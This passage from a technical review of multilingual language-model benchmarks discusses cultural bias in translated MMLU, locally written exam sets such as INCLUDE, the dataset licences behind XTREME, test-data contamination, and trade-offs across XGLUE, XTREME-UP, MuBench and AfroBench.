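Singh's team then ranked 14 models on each group of questions in every language and compared these rankings with those on all 2,850 questions. The neutral questions produced an average of 3.4 rank changes per language, adding up to 3.7 positions. The sensitive ones produced 5.7 changes, adding up to 7.3 positions. Singh's team concludes that cultural sensitivity significantly affects rankings and recommends reporting the two groups separately.

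The recommendation is sensible, but the comparison would favour that conclusion even if culture had no effect. Let *c* be a model's score on the sensitive questions and *n* its score on the neutral ones. Its score on the whole set is then 0.28*c* + 0.72*n*, which means that

*c* − whole = 0.72 (*c* − *n*)

*n* − whole = −0.28 (*c* − *n*)

Every model's score therefore moves 2.6 times as far on the sensitive questions as on the neutral ones, only because there are fewer sensitive questions. Any other split of the same sizes would have the same effect. A fair test would compare the sensitive questions with random samples of 792 questions.

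The sensitive and neutral questions also differ in subject. Humanities make up 56% of the sensitive questions and 10% of the neutral ones, while science and mathematics make up 3% of the sensitive questions and 45% of the neutral ones. A model that is good at philosophy and bad at algebra would therefore rank higher on the sensitive questions, regardless of what it knew about any culture. On the full set, models scored higher on the sensitive questions, which Singh and colleagues attribute to this mix of subjects.

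A later test found much smaller differences in ranking. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) ranked 29 models on the sensitive and neutral parts of translated MMLU. The rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.91 to 0.94, where 0.92 means that about 96% of model pairs come in the same order. The models ranged from under 2 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, so many pairs were easy to order. Rankings of a few models of similar strength could still differ more.

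Sorting MMLU's questions can reduce its American bias but can't add questions about Armenia or Nepal. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) collects such questions from existing exams, including those for schools, universities, professional certificates, and driving and marine licences. The collection has 197,243 multiple-choice questions from 1,926 exams in 52 countries and 44 languages. About 40% came from earlier datasets, and native speakers checked the rest against the original documents. Models are tested on a sample of 22,635 questions, with at most 550 per language.

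GPT-4o scored about 77% on that sample in 2024, and its low scores were often on questions that required local knowledge. In Greek it averaged 71.3% but scored 54.1% on medical licensing questions. In Persian it scored 43.2% on professional certification and above 66% in geography and sociology.

These figures don't separate local knowledge from difficulty, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge. Mathematics and chemistry, which are the same everywhere, were among the hardest subjects. Romanou and colleagues made a closer comparison in history, where some countries set exams on both national and world history. GPT-4o did better on world history in every language with both kinds of exam except Telugu. That is fairly good evidence that it lacks local knowledge, although national history exams may also go into more detail.

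### Which tests agree with people's judgments

If locally written tests are better than translated ones, their results should agree more closely with speakers' opinions of the models. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* provides the most cited evidence that they do. In Chinese, the rank correlation with user votes on Chatbot Arena was 0.68 for CMMLU, a collection of Chinese exam questions, and 0.47 for machine-translated MMLU. The correlation for Global MMLU's professional Chinese translation was only slightly higher, at 0.49.

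This comparison covers one language and one local test. With 30 models, a correlation of 0.47 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.71, which includes 0.68, though the comparison is somewhat firmer than that suggests because both tests were run on the same models. Two translated tests also had higher correlations than CMMLU in Chinese: ARC, which covers science, at 0.82, and MGSM, which covers mathematics and was higher still. A test's subject seems to matter at least as much as whether its questions were translated or written locally.

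In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann's team object that such comparisons don't allow for a model's general strength, which makes almost any two tests agree to some extent. They took seven tests written in Nordic and Baltic languages and asked whether a model's score on MMLU, translated into the same language by DeepL, helped predict its score on the local test. They fitted the equation

local score = *a* + *b*₁ × log(model size) + *b*₂ × reading score + *b*₃ × translated MMLU score

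with and without the last term. The reading score, from a comprehension test called Belebele, stands for general proficiency in the language. If translated MMLU carries information beyond size and proficiency, adding it should explain more of the variation in local scores.

| Local test | Rank agreement (tau) | Extra variation explained | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 12.8% | Robust |
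| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 2.4% | Robust |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 0.87 | 7.6% | Robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 4.1% | Robust |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 0.9% | Marginal |
| INCLUDE, Estonian | 0.72 | 5.9% | Marginal |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 3.5% | None |

"Robust" means the effect stayed significant no matter which of the 17 model families the team left out. The gain on the Estonian school exams is small because size and reading score already explained 95% of the variation.

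Translated MMLU did best where the local test covered similar school or professional subjects. It added nothing reliable for the test of facts about Swedish people and events (p = 0.242). A developer could therefore use a translated exam to choose a model for Swedish students, but not for a Swedish newspaper's archive. Format may partly explain the contrast, since the Swedish facts test was the only one in which models wrote their own answers. Translated tests can still be useful for local content, since the result was robust for the Norwegian quiz, which covers Norwegian culture, geography and current affairs.

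All five languages are European and DeepL produced all the translations, so the results may not hold for Amharic or Khmer. The review *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) cites DaKultur, a 2025 study that found machine-translated data inadequate for testing what models know about Danish culture.

### Breadth against local content

Uppadhyay and colleagues found that the datasets covering the most languages are the most translated and the least rooted in local culture. Datasets for European and East Asian languages rely most on translation, while those for sub-Saharan Africa have the largest share of locally written data. African researchers built several datasets from scratch, such as MasakhaNER for named-entity recognition. Translating an English benchmark into many languages also carries over any contamination from models having memorised the English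 source.

*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* reports that 61.4% of benchmarks from 2021 to 2024 involve no translation. That study counted papers, while the audit counts pairs of a dataset and a language, so the figure does not necessarily contradict the audit. An exam translated into 40 languages counts once in the study and 40 times in the audit, while a new Polish exam counts once in both. Researchers write many local tests, but most cover few languages.

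Only eight of the audit's 51 benchmarks describe their annotators' backgrounds, so readers usually can't check whether a "native" test came from people who live where the language is spoken.

Defenders of translation reply that scores can be compared across languages only if the questions are parallel. *MuBench* makes this argument against INCLUDE and similar collections, and Romanou and colleagues concede that INCLUDE's questions don't correspond from one language to another. If a model scores 80 on INCLUDE in Italian and 65 in Nepali, it may be worse at Nepali or the Nepali exams may be harder. The argument is right for XTREME, which is meant to measure transfer. Even the American content does limited harm there, because a model that can answer a question about American law in English but not in Swahili has failed to transfer that knowledge.

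Test data doesn't need to be parallel across languages to show which of several models works best in Nepali, because every model is tested on the same Nepali data. Companies choosing a model for one country and researchers building a model for one language make this kind of comparison.

Parallel questions don't guarantee comparable scores either. When Romanou's team raised the limit on GPT-4o's responses from 50 tokens to 512, the model's average score on INCLUDE rose by 3.1 points, but its Uzbek score rose by 17.2 because its Uzbek responses tended to give an explanation before the answer. A short limit would distort scores on a translated test in the same way.

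Keeping a test parallel across languages can also remove the local content that people want. When a check flagged an item in one language, *MuBench* removed it from every language. The checks flagged 48,212 items as culturally sensitive, about 1% of the total, but the final benchmark is 9% smaller than the original, partly because *MuBench* also dropped poor translations. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, lost 28% of its items.

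Some designers adapt the questions instead of deleting them. For a Slovenian test of implied meaning, designers replaced cultural references and sometimes rewrote whole examples, according to Vintar and colleagues. The result suits Slovenian readers better, but comparisons with English are less exact because the rewritten examples are different questions.

Questions written in a local language can also be translated into English. Romanou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Etxaniz and colleagues that tested models on local and general knowledge with parallel questions in English and Basque. If a model answers a question about Basque history correctly in English but not in Basque, it has the knowledge but can't use it in Basque. If it fails in both languages, it probably never learned the fact. A test only in Basque can't distinguish between these failures, and a translated American exam wouldn't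 include the question.

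## Licences: who may use and redistribute the data

Anyone who wants to publish a translation of a test needs permission from whoever owns the rights to the test. A dataset's licence sets out what the owner allows. If a dataset has no licence, copyright law generally gives others no right to publish copies or translations, even when the files are free to download.

For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues required licences that "allow use and redistribution for research purposes". Hu and colleagues kept this rule for XTREME and called such a licence "permissive". Programmers use that word more narrowly, for licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which let anyone change and sell the work. XTREME's rule requires permission only for research, so a dataset closed to commercial users can still qualify.

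Neither rule mentions the right to change the data, which matters a lot for a multilingual benchmark. According to Google's code page for XTREME, the team released machine translations of six datasets. A dataset whose licence allowed redistribution but no changes would have met the criterion, but the team could not have published a translation of it.

### What each kind of licence allows

Many datasets use standard licences from Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation. These licences combine up to four conditions:

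- Attribution (BY): users must credit the source.
- Share-alike (SA): anyone who publishes a changed version must put it under the same licence.
- Non-commercial (NC): users may not use the data for commercial purposes.
- No-derivatives (ND): users may not publish changed versions.

With CC0, from the same organisation, the owner gives up all rights to the data. The table shows what a third party may do under each kind of licence. Re-splitting means moving examples between the training, development and test parts.

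| Licence | Publish a translation | Publish a new split | Host a copy | Use in a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CC BY, Apache 2.0 | Yes, with credit | Yes, with credit | Yes, with credit | Yes |
| CC BY-SA | Yes, under the same licence | Yes, under the same licence | Yes | Yes |
| CC BY-NC | Non-commercially | Non-commercially | Non-commercially | Not for commercial purposes |
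| CC BY-ND | No | Probably, if the text is unchanged | Yes | Yes |
| Academic research only | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms | Often not | No |
| None | Only with permission | Only with permission | Only with permission | Doubtful |

Share-alike terms apply when someone publishes a changed version of a dataset. They do not stop a company from testing its model on the data, or require it to release anything if that is all it does. They do affect people who extend a dataset. *Universal NER (2023)*, for example, added name labels to the Universal Dependencies treebanks, the source of XTREME's tagging data. It describes the treebanks as CC BY-SA, and so released its own data under the same licence.

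Non-commercial terms are the hardest to apply because they depend on why the data is used rather than who uses it. A university laboratory that tests a product for a paying client is probably breaking them, while a company researcher who tests a new method for a published paper may not be. It is open to dispute whether a company breaks them by scoring its model on a test with a non-commercial licence and advertising the result.

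### XTREME's nine licences

To do something with a whole benchmark, a user needs permission to do it with every part. If *A*₁ is the set of uses that the first dataset's licence allows, and so on, then the uses allowed for all of XTREME are

*A* = *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*₉

If eight licences allow a use and one forbids it, that use is outside *A*. The user can leave out the dataset whose licence forbids the use, but the average of the other eight is not an XTREME score and can't go on the leaderboard.

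*Rethinking what Matters* lists a licence for each of the nine datasets. It presents them as the contents of XTREME-R, although XTREME-R had dropped two of them. Other pages confirm some of its entries. Meta's *mlqa* page gives CC BY-SA 3.0, and the *xquad* page of SEACrowd, a project that collects Southeast Asian datasets, gives CC BY-SA 4.0. For PAWS-X, the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face reproduces a statement that anyone may use the data for any purpose and that Google would appreciate an acknowledgement.

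| Dataset | Licence | University: research | Company: product work | Translator: publish a version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | CC BY-NC 4.0 in most records | Yes | No | Non-commercially |
| PAWS-X | Free for any purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| POS (Universal Dependencies) | Varies by treebank, often CC BY-SA | Yes | Depends on the treebank | Usually, under the same licence |
| NER (WikiANN) | Reported as Apache 2.0 | Yes | Probably | Probably |
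| XQuAD | CC BY-SA 4.0 | Yes | Yes | Under the same licence |
| MLQA | CC BY-SA 3.0 | Yes | Yes | Under the same licence or a later version |
| TyDiQA-GoldP | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BUCC | Academic research only | Yes, but perhaps not hosting | No | Only with permission |
| Tatoeba | CC BY 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with credit |
| **All nine** | | **Yes, but perhaps not hosting** | **No** | **Only with permission for BUCC** |

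A university can therefore run the whole benchmark, but a company can't use XNLI or BUCC to develop a product.

BUCC may not meet XTREME's own licensing criterion, which requires a right to redistribute the data. *Rethinking what Matters* notes that redistribution of BUCC's data "may be restricted". Hu and colleagues don't discuss this, and XTREME-R dropped BUCC in 2021 for other reasons.

*Rethinking what Matters* gives CC0 as the licence for the tagging treebanks, which conflicts with the CC BY-SA given in *Universal NER*. Neither label fits the whole collection, because licences vary by treebank and some bar commercial use. A company would have to check the treebank licences for all 33 languages.

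Six of the nine datasets also contain text from Wikipedia, whose writers publish under CC BY-SA. A dataset's makers can license their own questions and labels more permissively, but they can't waive the licence on the Wikipedia passages. A translator of TyDiQA-GoldP would be wise to treat its passages as share-alike, whatever licence the dataset has.

Translators who combine datasets may also face conflicting licences. Suppose someone rewrites items from XNLI and XQuAD into one Hausa test. XQuAD's share-alike term requires a licence that allows commercial use, but XNLI's non-commercial term forbids it, so nobody can publish the merged test without further permission. The translator can instead publish two separate files, each with its own licence.

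### Download scripts

XTREME avoids much of the redistribution problem by providing a script that downloads most of its datasets from elsewhere on the web and converts them to a common format. The exception is WikiANN, which users download by hand, following Google's instructions, as a file called AmazonPhotos.zip. When a script fetches a dataset from its original host, the benchmark's makers don't have to publish a copy. Users must still follow the original licence, so downloading XNLI this way doesn't give a company the right to use it commercially.

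Scripts can also let users rebuild data that a licence prevents others from redistributing. PAWS, the English source of PAWS-X, has one part made from Wikipedia sentences and another from Quora questions. According to Hugging Face, the Quora part isn't available because of the licence on the original questions. Users download those questions themselves and run scripts that produce the sentence pairs and attach the labels. PAWS-X took its translated pairs only from the Wikipedia part.

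Scripts are risky because the data stays under someone else's control. A host may delete or correct a file, so two laboratories that ran the same script a year apart may have tested on different questions. For *XDecideBench*, a benchmark of 88,425 texts in 122 languages, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) plan a safer version of the method. They will publish lists of item identifiers, the exact version of each source, and a hash of each item, which is a short code that changes if the text changes. A user can then rebuild the benchmark and detect any text that has changed or vanished, but can't recover the original from these files.

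### What the criterion kept out

Wang and colleagues turned down many of the roughly 30 proposals for SuperGLUE because of licensing, complex formats or too little headroom. They don't say how many they rejected for each reason, and they name rejected tasks only with the creators' permission, so the effect of the licence rule alone is unknown.

SuperGLUE excludes many datasets of medical texts because researchers usually need explicit permission and credentials from the owners to see them. These datasets would probably have failed its rule against specialist knowledge anyway, but for a benchmark meant to include medical tasks, access rules would be the main obstacle.

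Hu and colleagues list no datasets that they rejected over licences, but Enevoldsen's team removed tasks from *MMTEB* for several reasons, including unclear licences. A benchmark can therefore lose data through poor record-keeping, even when the owners might have been happy to share it.

### When the records disagree

Licence records are often wrong, and they can also be confusing, as XNLI's are. In 2018, Conneau and colleagues wrote that the corpus "may be modified and redistributed". They explained that most of its sentences came under the terms of the Open American National Corpus, which allow free use, changes and sharing. The fiction sentences came from *Captain Blood*, a 1922 novel that is in the public domain in the United States but perhaps not elsewhere. The dataset's website, *The Cross-Lingual NLI Corpus (XNLI)*, refers readers to the paper for the licence, while the description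 on GitHub refers them to a licence file as well.

Later records mostly give CC BY-NC 4.0, including SEACrowd's entry for Conneau and colleagues' corpus, *Rethinking what Matters* and *XDecideBench*. The dataset catalogue for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, lists Conneau and colleagues' corpus with "No known license". A Thai copy on Hugging Face is labelled CC0, which would allow any use. The 2018 terms and the non-commercial licence may cover different material, since the translations were new work but the source sentences already existed. A company that can't get an answer from the owners should assume the stricter terms apply.

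The confusion extends to models trained on the data. Combessie wanted to build a version of XLM-R fine-tuned on XNLI into a software plugin, and asked about its licence in a Hugging Face forum post, *What's the license of joeddav/xlm-roberta-large-xnli?* The model's developer replied that XLM-R had an MIT licence, so the fine-tuned model now had one too, and linked to XNLI's licence. The law is unsettled on whether a non-commercial licence on training data restricts use of the resulting model.

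Copies of other XTREME datasets have similar errors. HyperAI's *XQuAD 跨语言问答数据集* lists XQuAD as CC BY 4.0, although the download contains a file named for CC BY-SA 4.0. The data site Baselight labels both XQuAD and MLQA as CC0. TensorFlow lists no known licence for XTREME or MLQA, although Meta's page gives one for MLQA. XTREME's Hugging Face page has six licence tags, which don't show which licence belongs to which dataset. Someone who reposts a dataset can't remove the owner's conditions, so a person who trusts a wrong label can still infringe copyright.

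In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues measured how common such errors are. They traced more than 1,800 text datasets for training language models back to their sources and compared the licences they found with those listed on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets and had errors in more than 50%. Datasets closed to commercial use held a disproportionate share of the material in low-resource languages, so companies that comply with the licences have less data to use in those languages.

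A follow-up audit from 2024, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences of their own, but more than 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources with non-commercial restrictions. Both audits concern training data, so their rates may not apply to test sets. But test sets can also lose licence conditions when they are built from other datasets.

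AfriXNLI consists of XNLI test sentences translated into African languages, and its dataset page lists the licence as Apache 2.0. *Rethinking what Matters* accepts that label, but Šuppa and Kopčan treat the dataset as non-commercial because it derives from XNLI. They also treat AmericasNLI, which covers Indigenous languages of the Americas, as non-commercial, although it is labelled CC BY-SA. For InjongoIntent, a collection of requests in African languages, they found three conflicting licences. Of the 14 sources they list, four have a conflict or terms stricter than the label, and three of those four are for low-resource languages. The sample is too small to estimate a rate, but low-resource languages have few other tests.

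### Licences that reserve rights for speakers

Some communities object to open licences because outsiders can profit from their language data and give nothing back. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, uses the Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship. Outsiders have to ask for permission, and their use of the material should benefit Māori. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, drafted at the University of Pretoria in South Africa, lets people in Africa and other developing countries use the data more freely than those in richer countries, who have to give something in return.

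Supporters of reserving rights argue that the same licence terms can benefit some users more than others. If a small radio station releases its recordings under CC BY, a large technology company can turn them into a product within weeks, while the station lacks the computers to do the same. The company might then sell the product back to the speakers. Reserved rights give the community something to bargain with, and licensing income could pay for more recordings.

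Critics argue that extra licence conditions prevent useful work as well as exploitation. A student abroad may give up on a Māori test that requires written permission and use a German one instead. It may also be unclear who can speak for a language with millions of speakers in several countries. Terms that vary by user are also incompatible with CC BY-SA, Wikipedia's licence, so nobody could merge the data with Wikipedia passages.

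Data that needs permission for each use would fail XTREME's criterion, because users couldn't redistribute it. A tiered licence might pass if its research terms were free for everyone. The criterion thus favours languages whose speakers have already agreed to open terms. A community could keep control of its test data by storing the questions on its own computer and running other people's models there. Researchers would still get scores, provided the community had the staff and computing power to run the models.

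### Open data and test security

The right to redistribute makes a test easier to check, but it also helps the test spread into training data. Public labels made it possible, for example, to find the doubtful answers in the Chinese part of XNLI. The same openness lets a web crawler collect the questions and answers together. Designers have several ways to limit this:

| Method | What it prevents | What remains possible |
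|---|---|---|
| Hidden labels and an evaluation server | Copying answers from the download | Working out the answers from the questions |
| Labels removed during preparation | Using the test set by accident | Finding the labels in the original dataset |
| Gated download, with an account or agreement | Collection by ordinary web crawlers | Reposting by anyone with access |
| Encrypted file with a published password | Collection as readable text | Reposting after decryption |
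| Questions and answers both private | Most copying | Leaks through companies whose models the tester queries |

SuperGLUE hides its labels and scores submissions on a server, which accepts at most two a day and six a month from each user. This limit slows attempts to work out the labels from scores. If a competitor changes one answer and the score rises, the new answer is right. At six submissions a month, recovering the 1,400 labels of the word-sense task one by one would take more than 19 years. A competitor could get them much faster by looking up the example sentences in the public dictionaries from which the labels came. Wang and colleagues forbid this, but the server can't detect it.

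XTREME's protection is weaker. Its preparation script removes the test labels and shuffles the sentences in the retrieval tasks, which Google says is to prevent accidental evaluation on the test sets. Anyone who wants the labels can usually get them from the original datasets, which were already published.

Licences can also make data harder to protect. Creative Commons terms forbid users to add restrictions when they pass the data on. Facebook's *CC BY-NC 4.0 License*, a summary of the licence for one of its datasets, rules out "legal terms or technological measures" that would limit what the licence permits. A designer who put XQuAD behind an agreement not to share it would probably break XQuAD's licence. XQuAD's owners could set such conditions on their own material, but the Wikipedia passages would still be under Wikipedia's terms.

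*Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi et al., 2023) recommends protecting test data by encrypting the files and choosing a licence that forbids the distribution of derivatives. The no-derivatives term makes it harder for others to repost altered questions, but it also prevents them from publishing translations, a serious drawback for a multilingual benchmark. The common-sense test Global PIQA is released under CC BY-SA, which allows changes and redistribution, including translations, with a request that users not train on it. Enforcing that request depends on someone discovering that a company ignored it, and most companies keep their training data secret.

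Hiding labels also protects a benchmark less than it did in 2019, when competitors ran their own models and uploaded only the answers. To test a commercial model today, a tester usually sends the questions to the company that runs it. The company may promise not to keep them, but the tester can't verify that. A strong model could answer most of the questions well enough to produce usable labels.

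Many designers compromise by publishing a labelled development set and hiding the test labels. Outsiders can check the public part for bad translations and wrong answers, and if the same people made both parts, the hidden part should have a similar error rate. This works well for English, where writing more questions is cheap. If a language has only 500 questions, publishing half of them leaves 250 for the test, and the margin of error for a score near 50% rises from 4.4 points to 6.2.

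## How other benchmarks weigh the same criteria

Money and data are limited, so meeting one criterion can make it harder to meet another. XTREME was designed to cover many languages and several levels of task, but it has test data for 44% of the possible combinations. Other teams ranked the criteria differently, and their results show what they gave up.

### Writing tasks in a few languages

*XGLUE* (Liang, Duan and colleagues, 2020), released at about the same time as XTREME, puts variety of tasks first. It has 11 tasks in 19 languages. Five tasks use published datasets, and the other six come from Microsoft's search, advertising and news services. Two of those six involve writing: a headline for a news article, and a question that a passage answers.

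The company's data covers only five languages for the headline task and six for the question task, all European. Only English and German have data for all 11 tasks, while Polish and Swahili have data for one each. The benchmark has data for 77 of its 209 combinations of task and language (37%), and English, German, French and Spanish account for 40 of the 77.

The table gives 2020 BLEU scores, which measure word overlap, for generating questions. Both models were trained only on English examples. Unicoder is a Microsoft model, and the version used here was pretrained to write in 100 languages.

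| Language | Who matched questions to passages | mBERT | Unicoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | People | 7.8 | 13.9 |
| German | People | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| French | People | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| Portuguese | A program | 0.1 | 9.5 |
| Spanish | A program | 0.1 | 14.8 |
| Italian | A program | 0.2 | 17.0 |

Outside English, mBERT's scores are too close to zero to show more than that it couldn't do the task. Unicoder's scores split by how the questions were matched. It scored below 5 in the two languages where people matched them, and 9.5 or more in the three where a program did so with just over 80% accuracy. A model trained only on English is unlikely to write better questions in Italian than in English, so differences in the data, rather than uneven transfer, probably explain much of the pattern. Current models write fluently in all six languages, but a designer who takes data from a company's logs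 still has the problem that differences in the data can look like differences in transfer.

In XGLUE's experiments, models also scored lower when trained only in English than when trained in all of a task's languages. On XNLI, a version of Unicoder averaged 75.3 after training on English, 76.4 after training on Spanish, Greek or Turkish, and 79.4 after training on all 15 languages. The difference was much larger for text generation, where one version's score for generating news headlines rose from 9.6 to 22.8 when it was trained on all five languages.

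### Starting from what speakers need

XTREME draws its tasks from available datasets. For *XTREME-UP*, Ruder, Clark and colleagues (2023) instead started with 88 under-represented languages and asked which tools their speakers lacked. They chose nine tasks, including speech recognition, reading scanned pages, autocomplete, and turning a request such as "wake me at 8 am" into a command.

They also gave up zero-shot transfer, which they considered scientifically compelling but less useful in practice. A model may train on no more examples in each language than an annotator could label in eight hours. The table compares that limit with the amount of data supplied for six of the tasks.

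| Task | Under-represented languages | Minutes per example | Examples in eight hours | Average supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 77 | 0.2 | 2,400 | 2,647 |
| Translation from English | 39 or 70 | 4.0 | 120 | 120 |
| Names | 20 | 0.3 | 1,600 | 1,401 |
| Commands | 9 | 2.0 | 240 | 273 |
| Questions and passages in one language | 6 | 3.0 | 160 | 426 |
| Scanned pages | 7 | 44.5 | 11 | 9 |

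The paper gives two figures for translation, 70 in a table and 39 in the text. Question answering goes well over the budget, perhaps because the team added unanswerable questions automatically.

In 2023, fine-tuning on even a little labelled data helped a lot. ByT5, a model with 580 million parameters, scored 84.0 on names after fine-tuning, while Flan-PaLM, about a hundred times larger, scored 12.9 with five examples in the prompt. Flan-PaLM scored higher only on translation, by 32.1 to 26.9. With the added labelled data, the scores no longer measure transfer from English alone. Ruder and colleagues advise against adding training data from ready-made translation systems, which may have learned from large amounts of translated text.

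The tasks that cover the most languages aren't the most informative. Speech recognition covers 77 languages, but the text-only models in the first experiments only corrected the transcripts of an existing speech recogniser, and ByT5 lowered the share of wrong characters in low-resource languages from 8.86% to 8.80%. The task would be a real test for a model that takes audio directly. The benchmark has data for at most about a third of its combinations of language and task.

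Licensing also limited language coverage. For scanned pages, the team used public-domain books, but found too few good ones in Hausa, Igbo, Malagasy, Yoruba and Zulu. Many of the available books were religious texts or grammars for missionaries.

### The same questions in every language

*MuBench* covers all 732 combinations of its 12 datasets and 61 languages, because GPT-4o translated the English datasets into the 60 other languages.

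Parallel items allow a measure that the regional benchmarks can't offer for most of their tasks. For any two languages, multilingual consistency is the share of questions to which a model gives the same answer in both, right or wrong:

consistency = questions with the same answer in both languages / all questions

GPT-4o's consistency across languages averaged 90% on easy science questions and 66% on recall of facts. A model that gives different wrong answers in Thai and Turkish may know little in either language, while one that makes the same mistake in both probably learned it once and carried it over. Consistency should be considered alongside accuracy, as the paper advises. The smallest Gemma 3 model had 86% consistency on an inference test but only 33% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. It probably gave almost every item the same label.

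Keeping the datasets aligned across languages limited their content. In all 12 datasets, the model chooses among given answers, so the benchmark doesn't test writing or word labelling. The cultural check, in which GPT-4o flagged sensitive items, also discarded many that people found acceptable, and each mistaken flag removed an item from all 61 languages. Annotators in 16 languages reviewed samples of GPT-4o's decisions, and in 12 of those languages they agreed with fewer than a fifth of its flags. Dutch annotators marked the same share of flagged and unflagged items, 23%, as culturally sensitive.

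With 3.9 million items, the full benchmark is also so expensive to run that a tester would have to use a sample. One pass would cost about $83,000 at the GPT-6.2 Astra prices and answer lengths from the earlier exam example, even if no language needed more tokens than English.

### Benchmarks for one region or language

A regional benchmark can use text that people wrote in its languages for other purposes. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023), which reached its present form in 2025, collects 22 datasets for 15 tasks in 64 African languages. The datasets include news articles with labelled parts of speech and tweets that annotators marked as hateful, abusive or neither.

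Most of the harder tests are translations, including the academic exams, science questions, school mathematics and inference pairs. Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024) produced three of these datasets for *IrokoBench* by having professionals translate English tests. They used only five of MMLU's 57 subjects, which they judged culturally neutral and easier to translate. Many African schools teach technical subjects only in English or French, so translators would have struggled to find the terms in local languages. The Ewe, Lingala and Wolof translators worked from French, so their exam questions were translated from a translation.

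AfroBench is broad, but it covers at most 28% of the possible combinations of language and dataset, and about 60% of its languages appear in fewer than five datasets. Ojo and colleagues accept that conclusions about these languages are tentative.

The local data shows weaknesses that the translated tests miss. Fine-tuned models scored 84.6 on labelling names and 93.7 on recognising what a user wants, against 40.7 and 74.0 for GPT-4o. On the translated inference pairs, GPT-4o scored higher, 64.3 to 61.4, partly because the fine-tuned models had African training data for the first two tasks but only English data for inference. GPT-4o dates from 2024. Averages over many languages suggest that later models do much better on exams in Yoruba and Igbo, but exam results are weak evidence of how well a model labels names.

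AfroBench-Lite, a cheaper version of AfroBench, has seven datasets in 14 African languages. At least five of the seven are translations, so testers who use it to save money lose most of the text originally written in African languages.

Some GLUE-style suites cover a single language, such as IndoNLU for Indonesian and ParsiNLU for Persian, while IndicNLPSuite covers a group of Indian languages. Vintar and colleagues describe several European ones. The Hungarian suite HuLu tests whether models can tell if a sentence is grammatical, using many examples from Hungarian linguistics books. Translating GLUE's English version of this test wouldn't work, because an error such as "she go home" disappears in a correct translation and has no exact counterpart in Hungarian. The Italian suite ITALIC takes all 10,000 of its questions from exams and other tests by Italian public bodies. In Polish, even the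 largest models did only moderately well on hand-written questions about grammar and vocabulary.

These suites typically can't show how well a model works across languages, because each has its own questions. Some keep a few translated tasks alongside the local ones, which allows a rough comparison on those tasks.

### What English benchmarks get cheaply

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Diversity | Training or running cost | Language coverage | Licensing |
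|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (2018) | No formal rule; human scores added later | Nine tasks on sentences and pairs | No limit | English | No formal rule |
| SuperGLUE (2019) | Beyond current systems, solvable by most educated speakers | Eight tasks, from words to paragraphs | No limit | English | Research use and redistribution |
| XTREME (2020) | Scores across languages below human ones | Nine datasets, from words to sentences; no writing | Under a day per task on one GPU | 40 languages, 44% of combinations | As SuperGLUE, but doubtful for BUCC |
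| XGLUE (2020) | No human scores | 11 tasks, two of them writing | English training data, no limit | 19 languages, 37% | Not stated in the paper |
| XTREME-UP (2023) | No human scores | Nine tasks that users need | Eight hours of labels per task and language | 88 languages, a third at most | Varies; public-domain books for scanned pages |
| MuBench (2025) | No human scores; easy stories to graduate science | 12 datasets, all with given answers | No training; 3.9 million test items | 61 languages, 100% | Depends on 12 English sources |
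| AfroBench (2025) | No human scores | 15 tasks, including writing | About $2,500 for each large commercial model | 64 languages, 28% at most | Varies across 22 datasets |
| Single-language suites | Varies | Can include tests of local grammar and culture | Usually small | One language or a few | Varies |

Nangia and Bowman could collect a human score for every GLUE task because they needed only English speakers. Collecting five answers to each of 500 items, at a minute per answer and SuperGLUE's average pay, would cost about $990 per task, or $8,900 for GLUE's nine tasks. The same work would cost about $121,000 for XTREME, which has 122 combinations of dataset and language outside retrieval, and about $724,000 for MuBench. XTREME uses human scores from English instead, and the four later benchmarks compare models only with one another.

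Original data takes less labelling time than its scarcity suggests. XTREME-UP estimates three minutes per question, so 500 questions take 25 hours in one language and 1,525 hours in 61. At the same pay, the 61 languages would cost about $36,000. But the estimate excludes training the annotators and checking their work, and someone also has to organise 61 teams. Translation needs organising too, and IrokoBench hired a coordinator for each language for work that took about two months. The fee for translating 1,020 inference pairs was only $550 in South Africa and $356 in Nigeria.

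An English-only benchmark has the same tasks in every language it covers because it covers only one. Among the multilingual benchmarks, only MuBench has the same tasks in every language, and it needed machine translation to achieve this.

English has a smaller advantage in licensing. SuperGLUE's designers still had to check eight tasks separately, though designers of multilingual benchmarks usually have more sources to check. The records for IrokoBench's inference data already list two conflicting licences, and Adelani and colleagues planned to release the benchmark under a third, CC BY-SA 4.0.

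### Which benchmarks developers report

Uppadhyay and colleagues examined reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 models released between 2024 and 2026, 15 of them with downloadable weights. Eight of the 23 (35%) had no reported results on any multilingual dataset. A table of models against datasets was 93% empty. The most popular datasets were INCLUDE, the translation set FLORES-200 and the mathematics test MGSM, but each had results in only four reports.

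Developers have no reason to run several versions of the same exam, so a sparse table isn't a fault in itself, but it does make models harder to compare. If four of 23 models have scores on INCLUDE, readers can compare only six of the 253 possible pairs on that benchmark.

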